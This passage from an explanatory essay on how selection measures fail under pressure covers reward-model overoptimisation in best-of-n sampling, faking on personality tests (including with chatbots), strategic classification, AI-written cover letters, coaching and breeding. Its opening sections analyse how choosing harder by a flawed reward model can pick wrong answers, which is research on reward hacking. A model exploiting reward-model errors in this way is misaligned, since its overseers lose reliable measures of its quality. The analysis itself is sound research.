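This number is very sensitive to the spread. If right answers have an SD of 1 and average 1 point more than wrong ones, the turning point is about n = 270,000 when wrong answers have an SD of 1.2, about 260 when their SD is 1.3, and about 7 when it is 1.5.

Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and an AI model. Most of the problems were in mathematics and programming. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance. As n grew, accuracy fell in some settings and kept improving or levelled off in others.

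More training data for the reward model raises the peak, but with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 8,192 answers per question, and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score across all values of n rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that grows by only 40% over that range. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns diminish under both.

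### When selecting harder still helps

Practitioners could reasonably object that choosing more strictly usually works, and that the alarming theorems describe limits nobody reaches. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if higher scores go with lower true quality somewhere among the top-ranked answers. If the errors are independent of true quality, this requires a fairly heavy tail. It cannot happen with normal errors, or with Laplace errors, which have slightly heavier tails and make the gain level off. If true quality is bounded, heavy-tailed errors eventually bring the chosen answer's quality back to the average. If the errors are instead largest for the worst answers, even normal errors can make the chosen answer worse than a random one.

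Khalaf and colleagues claim that, as n grows in best-of-n, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once. Gui and colleagues show something more cautious, which is probably safer to rely on. They find that true quality reverses no more often than the curve relating it to the score's rank, which can reverse several times. In an example from a footnote by Kwa and colleagues, average true quality rises, falls and then slowly rises again.

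Failures are uncommon in practice, at least for moderate n. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. Only one reward model clearly showed the rise and fall of the 2022 curve, with a peak at n = 2 and a loss of 6 percentage points in correctness by n = 32. For three others, choosing by score was harmful from the start. With the worst of these, the top-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random one.

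Checking how well a reward model ranks ordinary answers catches many of these cases. In Gui and colleagues' data, this check predicted which combinations would benefit from a smaller n almost as well as checking the top scores did. But a good result is no guarantee, since selection failed in one of their simulations even though the score put 83% of pairs in the right order.

This problem probably doesn't affect most employers. The many small errors in a long test partly cancel out, leaving a roughly normal distribution, and few employers hire less than 1% of their applicants. They do face diminishing returns. In the running example, going from the best 10% to the best 1% takes ten times as many applicants per job and raises the average goal by 0.45 SD, while the next tenfold increase adds 0.35 SD. The risk is greater when a single event, such as the marking fault, can produce an enormous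 score and selection is strict enough for such cases to fill the places.

Trials that sample only a few answers per question cannot rule out that danger. Gui and colleagues prove a bound under which a defect confined to the top 0.01% of answers can change how often the top-ranked of 32 answers is correct by at most about 0.3 percentage points, which few experiments would detect. With 10,000 answers per question, the same defect could determine most of the choices.

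## Candidates who fake: personality tests in hiring

Job applicants can easily and deliberately distort their scores on personality questionnaires, because they describe themselves and employers can rarely check the answers. An applicant might rate from 1 to 5 how well "I finish what I start" describes her. Most of these questionnaires cover the Big Five traits: conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and openness to experience.

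Conscientiousness is usually the most useful of these traits to an employer, but it predicts job performance only weakly. In *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (2022), Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm pooled 102 correlations between self-reported conscientiousness and supervisors' ratings of performance. The average was 0.17, which leaves little validity for faking to reduce.

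### How faking changes the ranking

Like practising for a test, faking does harm only when it raises some applicants' scores more than others'. In the simplest model,

applicant's score = honest score + faking

and the faking is unrelated both to the honest score and to later work. Then

validity with faking = honest validity / √(1 + k)

where k is the variance of the faking divided by the variance of the honest scores. If the two variances are equal, k is 1 and the validity falls to 71% of its former value. A questionnaire with an honest validity of 0.20 would drop to 0.14, and the gain from hiring the top-scoring 10% would drop from 0.35 SD to 0.25. If both parts follow a normal distribution, half of the hires' lead in score over the average applicant comes from having faked more than average.

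When a few applicants do all the faking, it can harm hiring more than the drop in validity indicates. Suppose one applicant in ten adds 2 SD to her score by faking and the other nine answer honestly. The test's validity is then 86% of what it would be if everyone were honest. An employer that hires half the applicants keeps 91% of the gain it would get if everyone were honest, but one that hires 10% keeps only 69%, and fakers take six in ten of its jobs. In an extreme example from Watrin and colleagues, three fakers among 100 applicants take all three vacancies.

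The simple model overstates how much applicants' scores vary. With k equal to 1, the SD of applicants' scores would be 41% larger than that of honest scores. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) pooled 20 studies in which the same people completed a questionnaire once as applicants and once with little at stake. They scored moderately higher as applicants, but their scores varied slightly less.

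Faking raises some scores only slightly, partly because many honest scores are already near the top of the scale. In *Testing personality in student selection*, Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025) tested 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria, first in a voluntary study and then in the admission exam. Scores rose on all five traits, by about 0.9 SD for emotional stability but only 0.2 SD for agreeableness. Average conscientiousness rose from 4.30 to 4.44 on a scale that ends at 5, and its SD fell from 0.52 to 0.46. In *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, Tett and Simonet (2021) point out that people who honestly rate themselves low on a trait have the most room to fake.

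A narrower spread of personality test scores is not evidence that faking is harmless, because faking can shrink the honest differences between applicants while adding unrelated ones. Suppose honest scores have an SD of 1, and faking shrinks the differences between them by 36% and adds unrelated variation with an SD of 0.64. The SD of the applicants' scores falls to about 0.9, and the test's validity falls to 71% of its honest value.

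### Why higher stakes can muddle a score

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model candidates who differ in their natural actions and their gaming ability. A candidate's natural action is what she would do if she had no reason to impress anyone, such as answering honestly. Her gaming ability is how easily she can raise her score. Either can produce a high score, so an employer cannot tell an honest, conscientious applicant from a skilled faker. As the stakes rise, the employer learns more from scores about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

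The same economists give a simple version in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*:

score = natural action + (manipulability × weight × gaming ability)

The weight is how strongly the selector's decision depends on the score. Manipulability is how easily candidates in general can change their scores. If natural action and gaming ability are unrelated, and the second term varies as much as the first, the score correlates with the natural action at 0.71, as in the faking model. Doubling the weight lowers the correlation to 0.45, and halving the original weight raises it to 0.89. An employer that relies less on the questionnaire should therefore get more honest answers.

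The result depends on candidates differing in their ability to game the test. Suppose they differed only in quality, and better candidates could raise their scores with less effort. In the standard economic model of this case, everyone may put effort into inflating their scores, but the employer loses no information because it can still infer each candidate's quality from their score.

*Muddled Information* also shows that sharing scores can make them less useful. If ten employers rather than one saw an applicant's questionnaire score, a high score would be worth more to her. She would have a stronger reason to fake, and the original employer could learn less from her answers.

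Higher stakes can make a score better at predicting what the selector wants. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar Brazilian students who took the same exam either for school accountability or for admission to top universities. When admission depended on the exam, the gap between richer and poorer students widened, as one would expect if richer families paid for preparation, but the scores also became more informative about how students would do at college. The model predicts a loss of information about natural ability, but success at college may also depend on other things that help students prepare for exams. Faking on a personality test could likewise carry some information about later job performance.

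### How much validity faking costs

Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, pooled 80 pairs of matched samples. In each pair, one sample answered honestly and the other had a motive to look good, either because they were real applicants (25 pairs) or because they had been told to fake (55 pairs). Depending on the trait, average validity was 0.05 to 0.08 lower in the motivated samples, which retained 64% to 72% of the validity found in the honest ones. The loss was largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability. If an employer hires the top 10%, a loss of this size lowers the average quality of its hires by 0.09 to 0.14 standard deviations.

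Another analysis from the same year found both a smaller drop in validity and a much larger one, depending on which studies were compared. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) first compared unmatched studies, with 20 samples from low-stakes settings and 215 from high-stakes ones. Average validity was 0.17 in the low-stakes samples and 0.13 in the high-stakes ones, about a quarter lower. In matched studies the figures were 0.27 and 0.12, a drop of more than half.

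The two high-stakes figures are almost the same, so nearly all of the disagreement is about how well honest answers predict performance. Unmatched studies can differ in the questionnaire, the job and how supervisors rate performance. If researchers happened to study low-stakes groups in jobs where personality matters less, the comparison would understate the loss. Matching removes many of these differences, so it is the better test of what faking does. However, 0.27 is high for a personality questionnaire. The matched studies may have used unusually good questionnaires or traits chosen to suit the job, so the proportion lost in them may not apply everywhere.

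The analysis by Speer and colleagues also covers a different mix of people. More than two thirds of its pairs involve people who were told to fake, which is more extreme than what applicants usually do. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which people told to fake raised their conscientiousness scores by 0.89 SD. In another review, applicants scored only 0.52 SD higher than non-applicants.

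Studies of real applicants have a different problem, range restriction. If an employer had used the questionnaire to reject the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, this alone would lower a correlation of 0.17 to 0.13. Range restriction could account for the whole gap between the unmatched studies. It is much less likely to explain the gap between the matched ones, since lowering 0.27 to 0.12 would require hiring only about the top eighth by that score alone. Studies that instruct participants to fake avoid this problem when nobody selects the participants by their scores. Speer and colleagues found lower correlations with both designs, which is good evidence that faking itself reduces them.

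Timing also complicates the comparison between applicants and existing workers. Watrin and colleagues found an average validity for conscientiousness of 0.18 among existing workers and 0.14 among applicants, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the existing workers took the questionnaire at about the time their supervisors rated them, whereas applicants had to take it earlier. In studies that measured performance later, the average was 0.14 for existing workers and 0.16 for applicants. People change after taking a job, so a questionnaire may predict less well after a year even if everyone answered it honestly.

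However, there were only 10 applicant samples, and the 95% confidence interval for their average ran from 0.08 to 0.20, which includes both no loss and a loss of more than half. Only about 12% of the studies that Watrin and colleagues found had tested real applicants and later measured their performance. The researchers also suspect that test publishers hold back unfavourable results, which would make the published averages too high.

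Faking probably reduces the validity of personality questionnaires by around a third, though the reduction varies a lot between settings. The remaining validity is still useful if the questionnaire is cheap. At a validity of 0.13, hiring the top 10% of scorers brings a gain of 0.23 SD over choosing at random. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) reach a similar view in their review, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*.

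### Is faking a useful skill?

Many psychologists used to think faking did negligible damage. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) reached that conclusion by studying social desirability, the tendency to give answers one thinks others will approve of. Questionnaires try to measure it with statements such as "I have never told a lie", which few people can truthfully endorse. Social desirability scores were related to real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness, and removing their influence did not change how well personality scores predicted job performance.

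This is good evidence against using such scales to correct applicants' scores, but weaker evidence that faking does no harm. Someone who claims never to have lied may be faking or may just be unusually upright, and a scale that can't tell these people apart can't show what would happen if the fakers answered honestly. Matched designs don't need to identify individual fakers, because they compare the same kind of test with and without a motive to fake. Their results contradict the claim that faking does little damage, although the loss is small in absolute terms.

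Some psychologists go further and consider faking a good sign. Tett and Simonet quote Kevin Murphy as saying, "I am more concerned about the failure to fake." In his view, people who don't realise when a situation calls for a socially acceptable answer may lack a skill they will need at work. His colleague John Hollenbeck gave the example of Disney staff, who have to keep smiling while children step on their feet.

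Even a weak link between faking and good work is enough to support this position. In the simple model, honest answers have a validity of 0.20 and faking varies as much as the honest scores. If faking itself correlates with job performance at just 0.08, the validity stays at 0.20. With a stronger link, faked answers would predict performance better than honest ones.

Cognitive ability may explain such a link. In *The "g" in Faking*, Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) asked 210 people to fake two questionnaires for three common jobs, and compared their answers with ideal profiles based on ratings by people in those jobs. The best fakers tended to have more acquired knowledge and, to a lesser extent, to be better at reasoning and at recognizing other people's emotions. Since cognitive abilities also help people do their jobs, a faked personality score can predict performance even if it contains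 little information about personality.

An experiment by Huber, Kuncel and colleagues suggests that faking does not just add noise to test scores. The participants were American adults with recent work experience, recruited online. Some of them completed an ordinary rating questionnaire twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job. Faking raised their scores by 0.81 SD on average, and their honest and faked scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.32. If faking had been pure noise, the average validity should have fallen from 0.15 to about 0.05, but it stayed at 0.15.

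The faked answers had become more alike across traits, as if each person were describing a single picture of the ideal employee. When the researchers removed this common element, the validity of the faked scores fell to 0.01. The validity of the honest scores was also low after the same step, at 0.06, so part of what honest answers predict comes from a common element too. The outcomes were mostly self-reported grades and behaviour at work, and it is unclear how far the result would hold for supervisors' ratings of people in real jobs.

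Tett and Simonet object that such a score no longer measures what the employer thinks it does. If it mainly reflects intelligence, an employer that also gives a cognitive ability test is paying to measure intelligence twice and may have no information about conscientiousness. They cite a study in which adding conscientiousness scores to cognitive ability scores improved prediction less when people faked. Other researchers have found more misconduct at work among people who faked conscientiousness.

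Supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of good work. An employee who is good at impressing an employer on a questionnaire may also be good at impressing a boss, perhaps by working hard only when the boss is watching. A correlation between faking and ratings could therefore make faking look more useful than it is. Sales figures are harder to inflate by making a good impression, and the evidence from them is mixed. Tett and Simonet cite one study in which people who faked more sold more, and another that found no relationship between impression management and retail sales.

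The psychologist Robert Hogan and his colleagues offered a different defence. They retested rejected applicants six months later, when they had good reason to try harder to impress, and found only trivial increases in their scores. The researchers concluded that people manage their image all the time, at work as much as on questionnaires, so faking doesn't matter. But other studies have found sizeable increases on retesting. Hogan's applicants may also have known that the personality scores carried little weight and worked on the other tests instead.

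Faking may reflect a useful skill, but the matched designs show that on average the skill does not make up for the information about personality that faking destroys. If it did, validity would hold steady or rise when people had a motive to fake. Speer and colleagues found a loss of validity even when the outcome was managers' ratings, where skill at making an impression should help most. The size of the loss varied with the type of outcome, so the skill may help more in some jobs than in others. Removing socially desirable answers does not guarantee better prediction. In a real hiring setting, *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (Dukanovic and Krpan, 2025) found less social desirability bias in personality traits inferred by a chatbot than in those from standard questionnaires, but the chatbot's results predicted less.

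### Answers from language models

An applicant can now paste the job description and the test questions into an AI chatbot instead of working out for herself what the employer wants to hear. Hogrefe's white paper *Faking Personality Assessment* cites surveys in which 29% to 38% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI for recruitment tests. Some of those people may never do so, and Hogrefe has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells such tests and advises employers on protecting them.

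In two experiments from 2024 that Hogrefe describes, language models given a job description generally produced more desirable personality profiles than students told to fake. The models did less well on integrity and on questions that make people choose between equally attractive statements. In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. ChatGPT did not consistently beat the humans when it had no coaching about how employers detect faking. Language models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so the results are best read as a lower limit on how much a model can now help an applicant fake.

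Evidence from real job applicants is more reassuring. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool looked for changes in scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their samples were large enough to detect very small shifts, so widespread cheating that greatly raised scores would have shown up. The shifts they found were negligible in practice and went in different directions.

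A stable average does not show that validity is unchanged, though. If 5% of applicants used AI and each gained 1 SD, the average would rise by only 0.05 SD, but those applicants would make up about 18% of hires at an employer that took the top 10%. AI may also have replaced some of the faking that people already did on personality questionnaires. Watrin and colleagues cite several studies estimating that 30% to 50% of applicants fake, and an applicant who would have claimed to be highly conscientious anyway gains little from a chatbot that makes the same claim.

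Copying a chatbot's answers could lower a test's validity without raising scores. In the experiment by Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, faked answers probably kept their validity because they reflected each person's own idea of a good employee. Answers copied from a chatbot contain much less information about the applicant's own judgement, which weakens the argument that faking shows a useful skill. If all applicants copied the same ideal answers, they would get the same high score and the employer could not rank them.

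## Raising the score without raising the ability

Candidates can also raise their scores without giving false answers. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) imagine a school that chooses pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so the measure would work well as long as nobody knew about it. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

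The number of books in a home probably predicts a child's success because other things, such as the parents' education, affect both. Buying more books doesn't change those things, so it raises the number without making the child more successful.

The same problem affects the employer's prediction line, which describes applicants as the employer finds them. In the running example, an applicant who scores 1 SD higher than another will on average be 0.5 SD better at the job. Suppose she raises her score by another 1 SD by learning tricks for multiple-choice questions, which doesn't improve her work. To gain as much through better work alone, she would have to improve by 2 SD, because scores are the sum of goal and error and have twice the SD of the goal. The line would predict a 0.5 SD improvement in both cases and be wrong each time, and the applicant has a good reason to prefer the tricks.

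In the causal kind of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the link between the goal and the measure can break at the measure itself, as when a teacher changes some of her pupils' marks, or at a step between the two. Suppose skilled applicants tend to be more confident, and interviewers give confident people higher marks. If an employer coached every applicant to the same level of confidence, marks would no longer predict skill, although nobody had become less skilled. The coaching would damage validity just as much if applicants arranged it themselves.

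### Telling gaming from improvement

Hardt and colleagues treat selection as a two-move game. The selector publishes a rule, and each candidate then changes her features if getting in is worth more to her than the money or effort the change takes. The selector wants to accept the candidates who were qualified before anyone changed their features.

In simple cases, the best response to gaming is to raise the bar. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, a book costs $5, and every family values a place at $500. If the school asks for 200 books, a family with 101 will spend $495 to qualify, while a family with 100 would have to spend $500 and so would gain nothing. The school admits the children it wanted, but families with between 101 and 199 books have to buy more just to qualify. The solution also depends on every family valuing a place equally. A family willing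 to spend more than $1,000 could get in even if it started with no books.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a selector can find a nearly optimal rule efficiently when costs have a simple structure like this one. For costs in general, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the researchers had estimated the spammers' costs badly.

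Their model counts every change as gaming, but some changes make people better at the job. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, the company's rule makes its applicants better. But if skilled programmers simply contribute more, an applicant who contributes more to impress the company is no more skilled than before. Contributions and skill could have the same correlation in both cases, so the company can't tell from its past records which is true.

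Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule brings about as

improvement = average goal after candidates respond − average goal before

If the result is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, it encourages gaming. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could use it to work out which variables cause which. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as discovering cause and effect. Intuition about causes is often unreliable. They note that rewarding employees for punctuality sounds like a plausible way to make them more productive, but evidence suggests otherwise.

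A selector might try to avoid the problem by using only measures that cause the goal. That rule of thumb is too strict, because a mere consequence of skill can also encourage people to improve. Suppose study raises skill, skill leads to contributions, and the company looks only at contributions. An applicant can increase her study by a and her contributions by b, at a cost of

½(p·a² + 2q·a·b + r·b²), where p·r − q² = 1

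Her best choice is a = −q and b = p, which changes her skill by −q. If study makes it easier to contribute, q is negative and the company gets applicants who are more skilled. If q is zero, she raises her score without changing her skill. If study and contributions compete for her time, q is positive, so she studies less and becomes less skilled.

Measures that cause the goal have a different advantage, because raising them also advances the goal. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank. A higher income helps people repay a loan, whereas education may be correlated with repayment only because both depend on social background. Suppose that everyone above a certain income repays, regardless of their other traits. If the bank lends based only on whether applicants reach that income, people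 just below it can get a loan only by earning more, and then they do repay. Góis and colleagues prove that such a rule makes no mistakes once applicants want the loan enough, and it keeps working if they want it even more.

The proof assumes that people can earn more when they try. If some people with high incomes still default, the bank faces a trade-off, because ignoring education makes its rule harder to game but discards information. Góis and colleagues tested their results only on artificial data.

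*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) points out that selectors often don't know which features cause the goal. It deals with this by assuming that the observed relationship between features and goal still holds after people change their features. Goodhart's law is about the cases where this assumption fails. For the school, the assumption would mean that newly bought books stored in an attic help a child as much as growing up in a house full of books.

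Knowing the causes still doesn't help if gaming is too cheap. In a single round of selection, candidates never choose to improve when a point gained by gaming costs less than a point gained by improving. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that repeated selection relaxes this condition, because an ability can be useful again in the next round. Improvement becomes possible when

(1 − βγ) × cost of improving < cost of gaming

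where βγ combines how much the candidate cares about the future and how much of the ability she keeps, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose improving costs three times as much per point as gaming. If both numbers are 0.9, the effective cost of improving drops to 0.57 times the cost of gaming. A test that people take once in their lives offers no such advantage.

### Signals that work because they cost something

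Effort that doesn't contribute to the goal can still make a measure informative. The economist Michael Spence described how this happens in his 1973 model of signalling, which *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies to job applications.

Suppose a carefully written application is worth $25 to a worker because it improves her chances. Writing one takes $10 worth of an able worker's time and $40 worth of a less able worker's. Because of this difference in effort, only able workers will write one, and the employer can recognise them by their applications even though writing one makes nobody better at the job.

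A signal of this kind must cost able candidates less than others, and the gap must be large compared with the reward. Suppose a writing tool cuts both costs by 90%, to $1 and $4. Able candidates still pay less, but everyone now finds a careful application worth writing, so employers can no longer use one to tell who is able.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert studied what happened on Freelancer.com when such a tool arrived. Employers there post short jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added its own tool, which writes a proposal with one click. Employers can't see who has used it. The study covers about 61,000 programming jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications.

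Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood its goal. Questions about tailoring to the particular job counted double, and workers got no credit for tailoring if they had pasted in an almost identical earlier proposal. Scores ran from 0 to 18. They also measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying.

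| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Cut in price that would help a worker as much as 1 SD more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star finish with 1 SD more tailoring | +5 percentage points | about 0 |

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored gave a worker the same advantage with employers as asking for about $26 less, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. Employers responded to tailoring, but not clearly to general qualities such as good English. They had reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent more time on an application tended to write a more tailored one, even when the researchers compared applications by the same person. Among workers who got the job, those with more tailored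 proposals were also more likely to complete it with a five-star rating.

In 2024, tailoring no longer predicted which workers would complete the job with five stars. Effort still did, about as well as before, but more effort no longer meant more tailoring. Proposals from the platform's tool had an average tailoring score of 11.9, more than twice the old average, and those that workers spent longer on were less tailored. Even with AI, tailoring varied more in 2024 than before, but clients could now learn little about workers from those differences.

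Only workers who got the job have these ratings, so range restriction could affect the comparison, but it is unlikely to explain the fall. Employers relied on tailoring more heavily before ChatGPT, which should have weakened the correlation among hires more in the earlier period than in the later one. The later result comes from only 1,659 hires, but even with that uncertainty, 1 SD more tailoring probably changed the chance of a five-star finish by no more than about 2.5 percentage points in either direction.

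Other things changed in those years. The average number of applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63, and more of them came from people who had never won a job on the platform. Employers may also have started giving their simplest tasks to AI. Still, the timing points to the writing tools. Among the same workers, average tailoring was steady before ChatGPT and jumped when the platform introduced its own tool.

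### A simulated market without signals

The platform's records don't include workers' ability, so Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT to estimate whether employers ended up with less able workers. In the model, able workers find it easier to put effort into an application, so they tend to tailor theirs more. The model's correlation between tailoring and ability was 0.55, higher than any of the average validities that Sackett and colleagues give for common hiring methods.

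The researchers then removed the written proposals from the simulated market, which left employers to choose by price, reputation and a few other visible facts. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market with proposals, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Competition on price made this worse, because able workers tended to have slightly higher costs and couldn't bid as low. Average wages fell by 5% and workers were 4% worse off overall. Employers were very slightly better off, since they paid less for their weaker hires.

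Nobody has observed these changes on the real platform. The simulation removes written signals completely, but employers in 2024 still valued tailoring at more than half its former dollar value. Galdin and Silbert also have no independent measure of ability, so they infer it from each worker's price and effort, assuming that able workers find effort easier. If some of the workers who put effort into a proposal just wanted that job more or were less busy that week, the simulation's estimate of what employers lost would be wrong.

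### How employers responded

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million applications on the same platform from January to September 2023, around the launch of its writing tool. They measured tailoring by how much the distinctive words in a letter overlapped with those in the job post. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so they could be compared with workers who couldn't.

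Using the tool made letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most from access, which narrowed the gap between careful and careless writers. Workers sent over three quarters of the letters within a minute of the click.

After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer starting a private chat with an applicant) fell by 52%. It fell by about half among employers who had recently hired someone on the platform and by just over a quarter among the others. Employers also started to give more weight to reputation, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no reputation yet.

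A callback shows what an employer thought of an application, so this result is about employers' trust in the measure rather than its validity. Employers could keep trusting letters that no longer predicted anything, or ignore letters that still did, so evidence of lost validity has to come from the finished jobs in Galdin and Silbert's data. The two findings are consistent, and employers seem to have reacted within a month of the launch.

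Employers also became more sceptical of letters written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for those letters, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Applicants who wrote their own letters may have lost part of their advantage because employers couldn't tell them from the rest. But some applicants who didn't use the tool had probably used ChatGPT instead, which the platform can't detect.

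Cui and colleagues found no visible change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. This doesn't contradict the simulation. The simulated market filled only 1.5% fewer jobs, which would be easy to miss, and the quality of the work could drop without changing the completion rate. Employers on Freelancer.com can also use reviews from earlier customers, except when someone is applying for a first job.

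Two field experiments with cover letters suggest that the effect depends on which part of a letter employers read. *Labor market signals* (2026), from Tilburg University, found that language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. The tool on Freelancer.com, by contrast, automated the part of the letter that employers cared about. When the recruiters in the experiments learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

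### Coaching and inflated scores

People prepared for tests long before they had chatbots. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, review what preparation does to scores on cognitive ability tests:

| Preparation | Typical gain in score |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test works | negligible |
| Taking a different version of the test again | 0.22 to 0.23 SD |
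| Taking the identical test again | 0.37 to 0.42 SD |
| Practising on sample questions | 0.22 to 0.40 SD |
| Coaching by an instructor | 0.33 to 0.64 SD |

The gains reflect real improvement at that type of question. Sommer and Arendasy favor the explanation that people learn which solution strategies work best on it. But the improvement does not carry over to the broader abilities that employers and universities are usually looking for.

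Coaching can be very unfair to the candidates who go without it while doing little harm to the employer. Suppose half the applicants in the running example take a course that raises their scores by 0.5 SD and does nothing for their work. The coached applicants get 71% of the jobs, but the test's validity drops only from 0.50 to 0.49, and the gain from hiring the top 10% drops only from 0.88 SD to 0.85 SD.

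Even this small loss is uncertain. Able people gain more than others from retaking a test, so retesting can widen real differences between candidates as well as add irrelevant ones. Unequal access to coaching may also have become less of a problem. Older studies found that children of richer and better educated parents got more preparation, but studies of more recent groups have not, possibly because universities and companies now offer cheap or free courses.

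Leaked questions are more harmful. When people memorise questions and pass them on, those questions become easier and separate strong candidates from weak ones less well. Scores may then partly reflect candidates' long-term memory.

In schools, the people preparing the candidates often have a stake in the scores too, as Campbell's law describes. In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools according to their pupils' results on a state test. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1998) compared those results with scores on a national test that had no consequences for the schools. Over two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of an SD on the state test and not at all on the national one. In mathematics, the gains were roughly four times as large on the state test as on the national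 one. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found a similar gap in Texas.

Gaming may not explain the whole gap. A state test follows the state's curriculum, so pupils may have learned material that the national test didn't cover. That could explain a larger gain in mathematics on the state test, but it is a weak explanation for a large gain in reading on the state test and none on the national one. Inflated averages also don't show how well scores still rank pupils or schools, since equal inflation everywhere would leave the ranking unchanged.

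### The h-index and scientific awards

Records of how a measure's validity changed over many years of use are rare, but one exists for the h-index, which universities consider when they hire and promote scientists. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) found that the correlation between the h-index and scientific awards in biology, computer science, economics and physics had fallen substantially over time.

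The study linked the h-index's decline as a predictor of awards to changes in authorship, which can happen without any gaming. Some physics experiments need thousands of people, and each may get full credit for every paper. A version of the index that divides the credit for citations among a paper's authors predicted awards better. One would also expect this decline if scientists had learned to raise their h-index without doing better science, for example by citing themselves or adding each other's names to papers.

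That version would work better whether the extra authors had built the detector or had just done a colleague a favour, so its success doesn't show how much of the decline came from gaming. Awards are also an imperfect measure of good science. Prize committees usually honour a few individuals, so as more research comes from large teams, awards may become a weaker guide to who did the work. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what each author contributed, which a list of names and citations doesn't show.

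## Selection over generations: what animal breeding shows

Farm animals cannot game the measures breeders use to select them. Breeding also differs from hiring because the selected animals become the parents of the next candidates, so each round of selection changes the population the breeder chooses from next. Breeders have recorded traits and pedigrees for decades, often for hundreds of thousands of animals, so researchers can follow a measure through many rounds of selection.

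### Heritability and genetic correlation

Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait that comes from inherited differences between animals. The rest comes from feed, illness and other circumstances, which parents don't pass on. In pigs, according to Swine Web's *Genetic Parameters and Their Use in Swine Breeding*, typical values run from 0.05 for survival to weaning to 0.55 for carcass length. Breeders use heritability to forecast the result of selection:

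average gain in the offspring = heritability × the parents' average lead

If growth has a heritability of 0.35 and both parents grow 100 grams a day faster than average, their offspring should grow about 35 grams a day faster.

Genetic correlation is the extent to which the inherited parts of two traits vary together in a population. It matters when a breeder chooses by one trait to improve another. What counts then is how well an animal's own score predicts the inherited part of the goal:

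validity for breeding = √(heritability of the measure) × genetic correlation

The formula assumes that the non-inherited influences on the measure are unrelated to the genes for the goal. With a heritability of 0.30 and a genetic correlation of 0.40, the validity is 0.22, and breeding from the top 10% improves the inherited part of the goal by 0.38 SD. Selection can lower both the heritability and the genetic correlation.

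### The Bulmer effect

Animals chosen by score vary less than the candidates they came from. The same narrowing, called range restriction, makes a good test look weak among an employer's hires, even though it still predicts well among applicants. In a herd, the next generation of candidates inherits part of the narrowing, so the score actually predicts less well among them.

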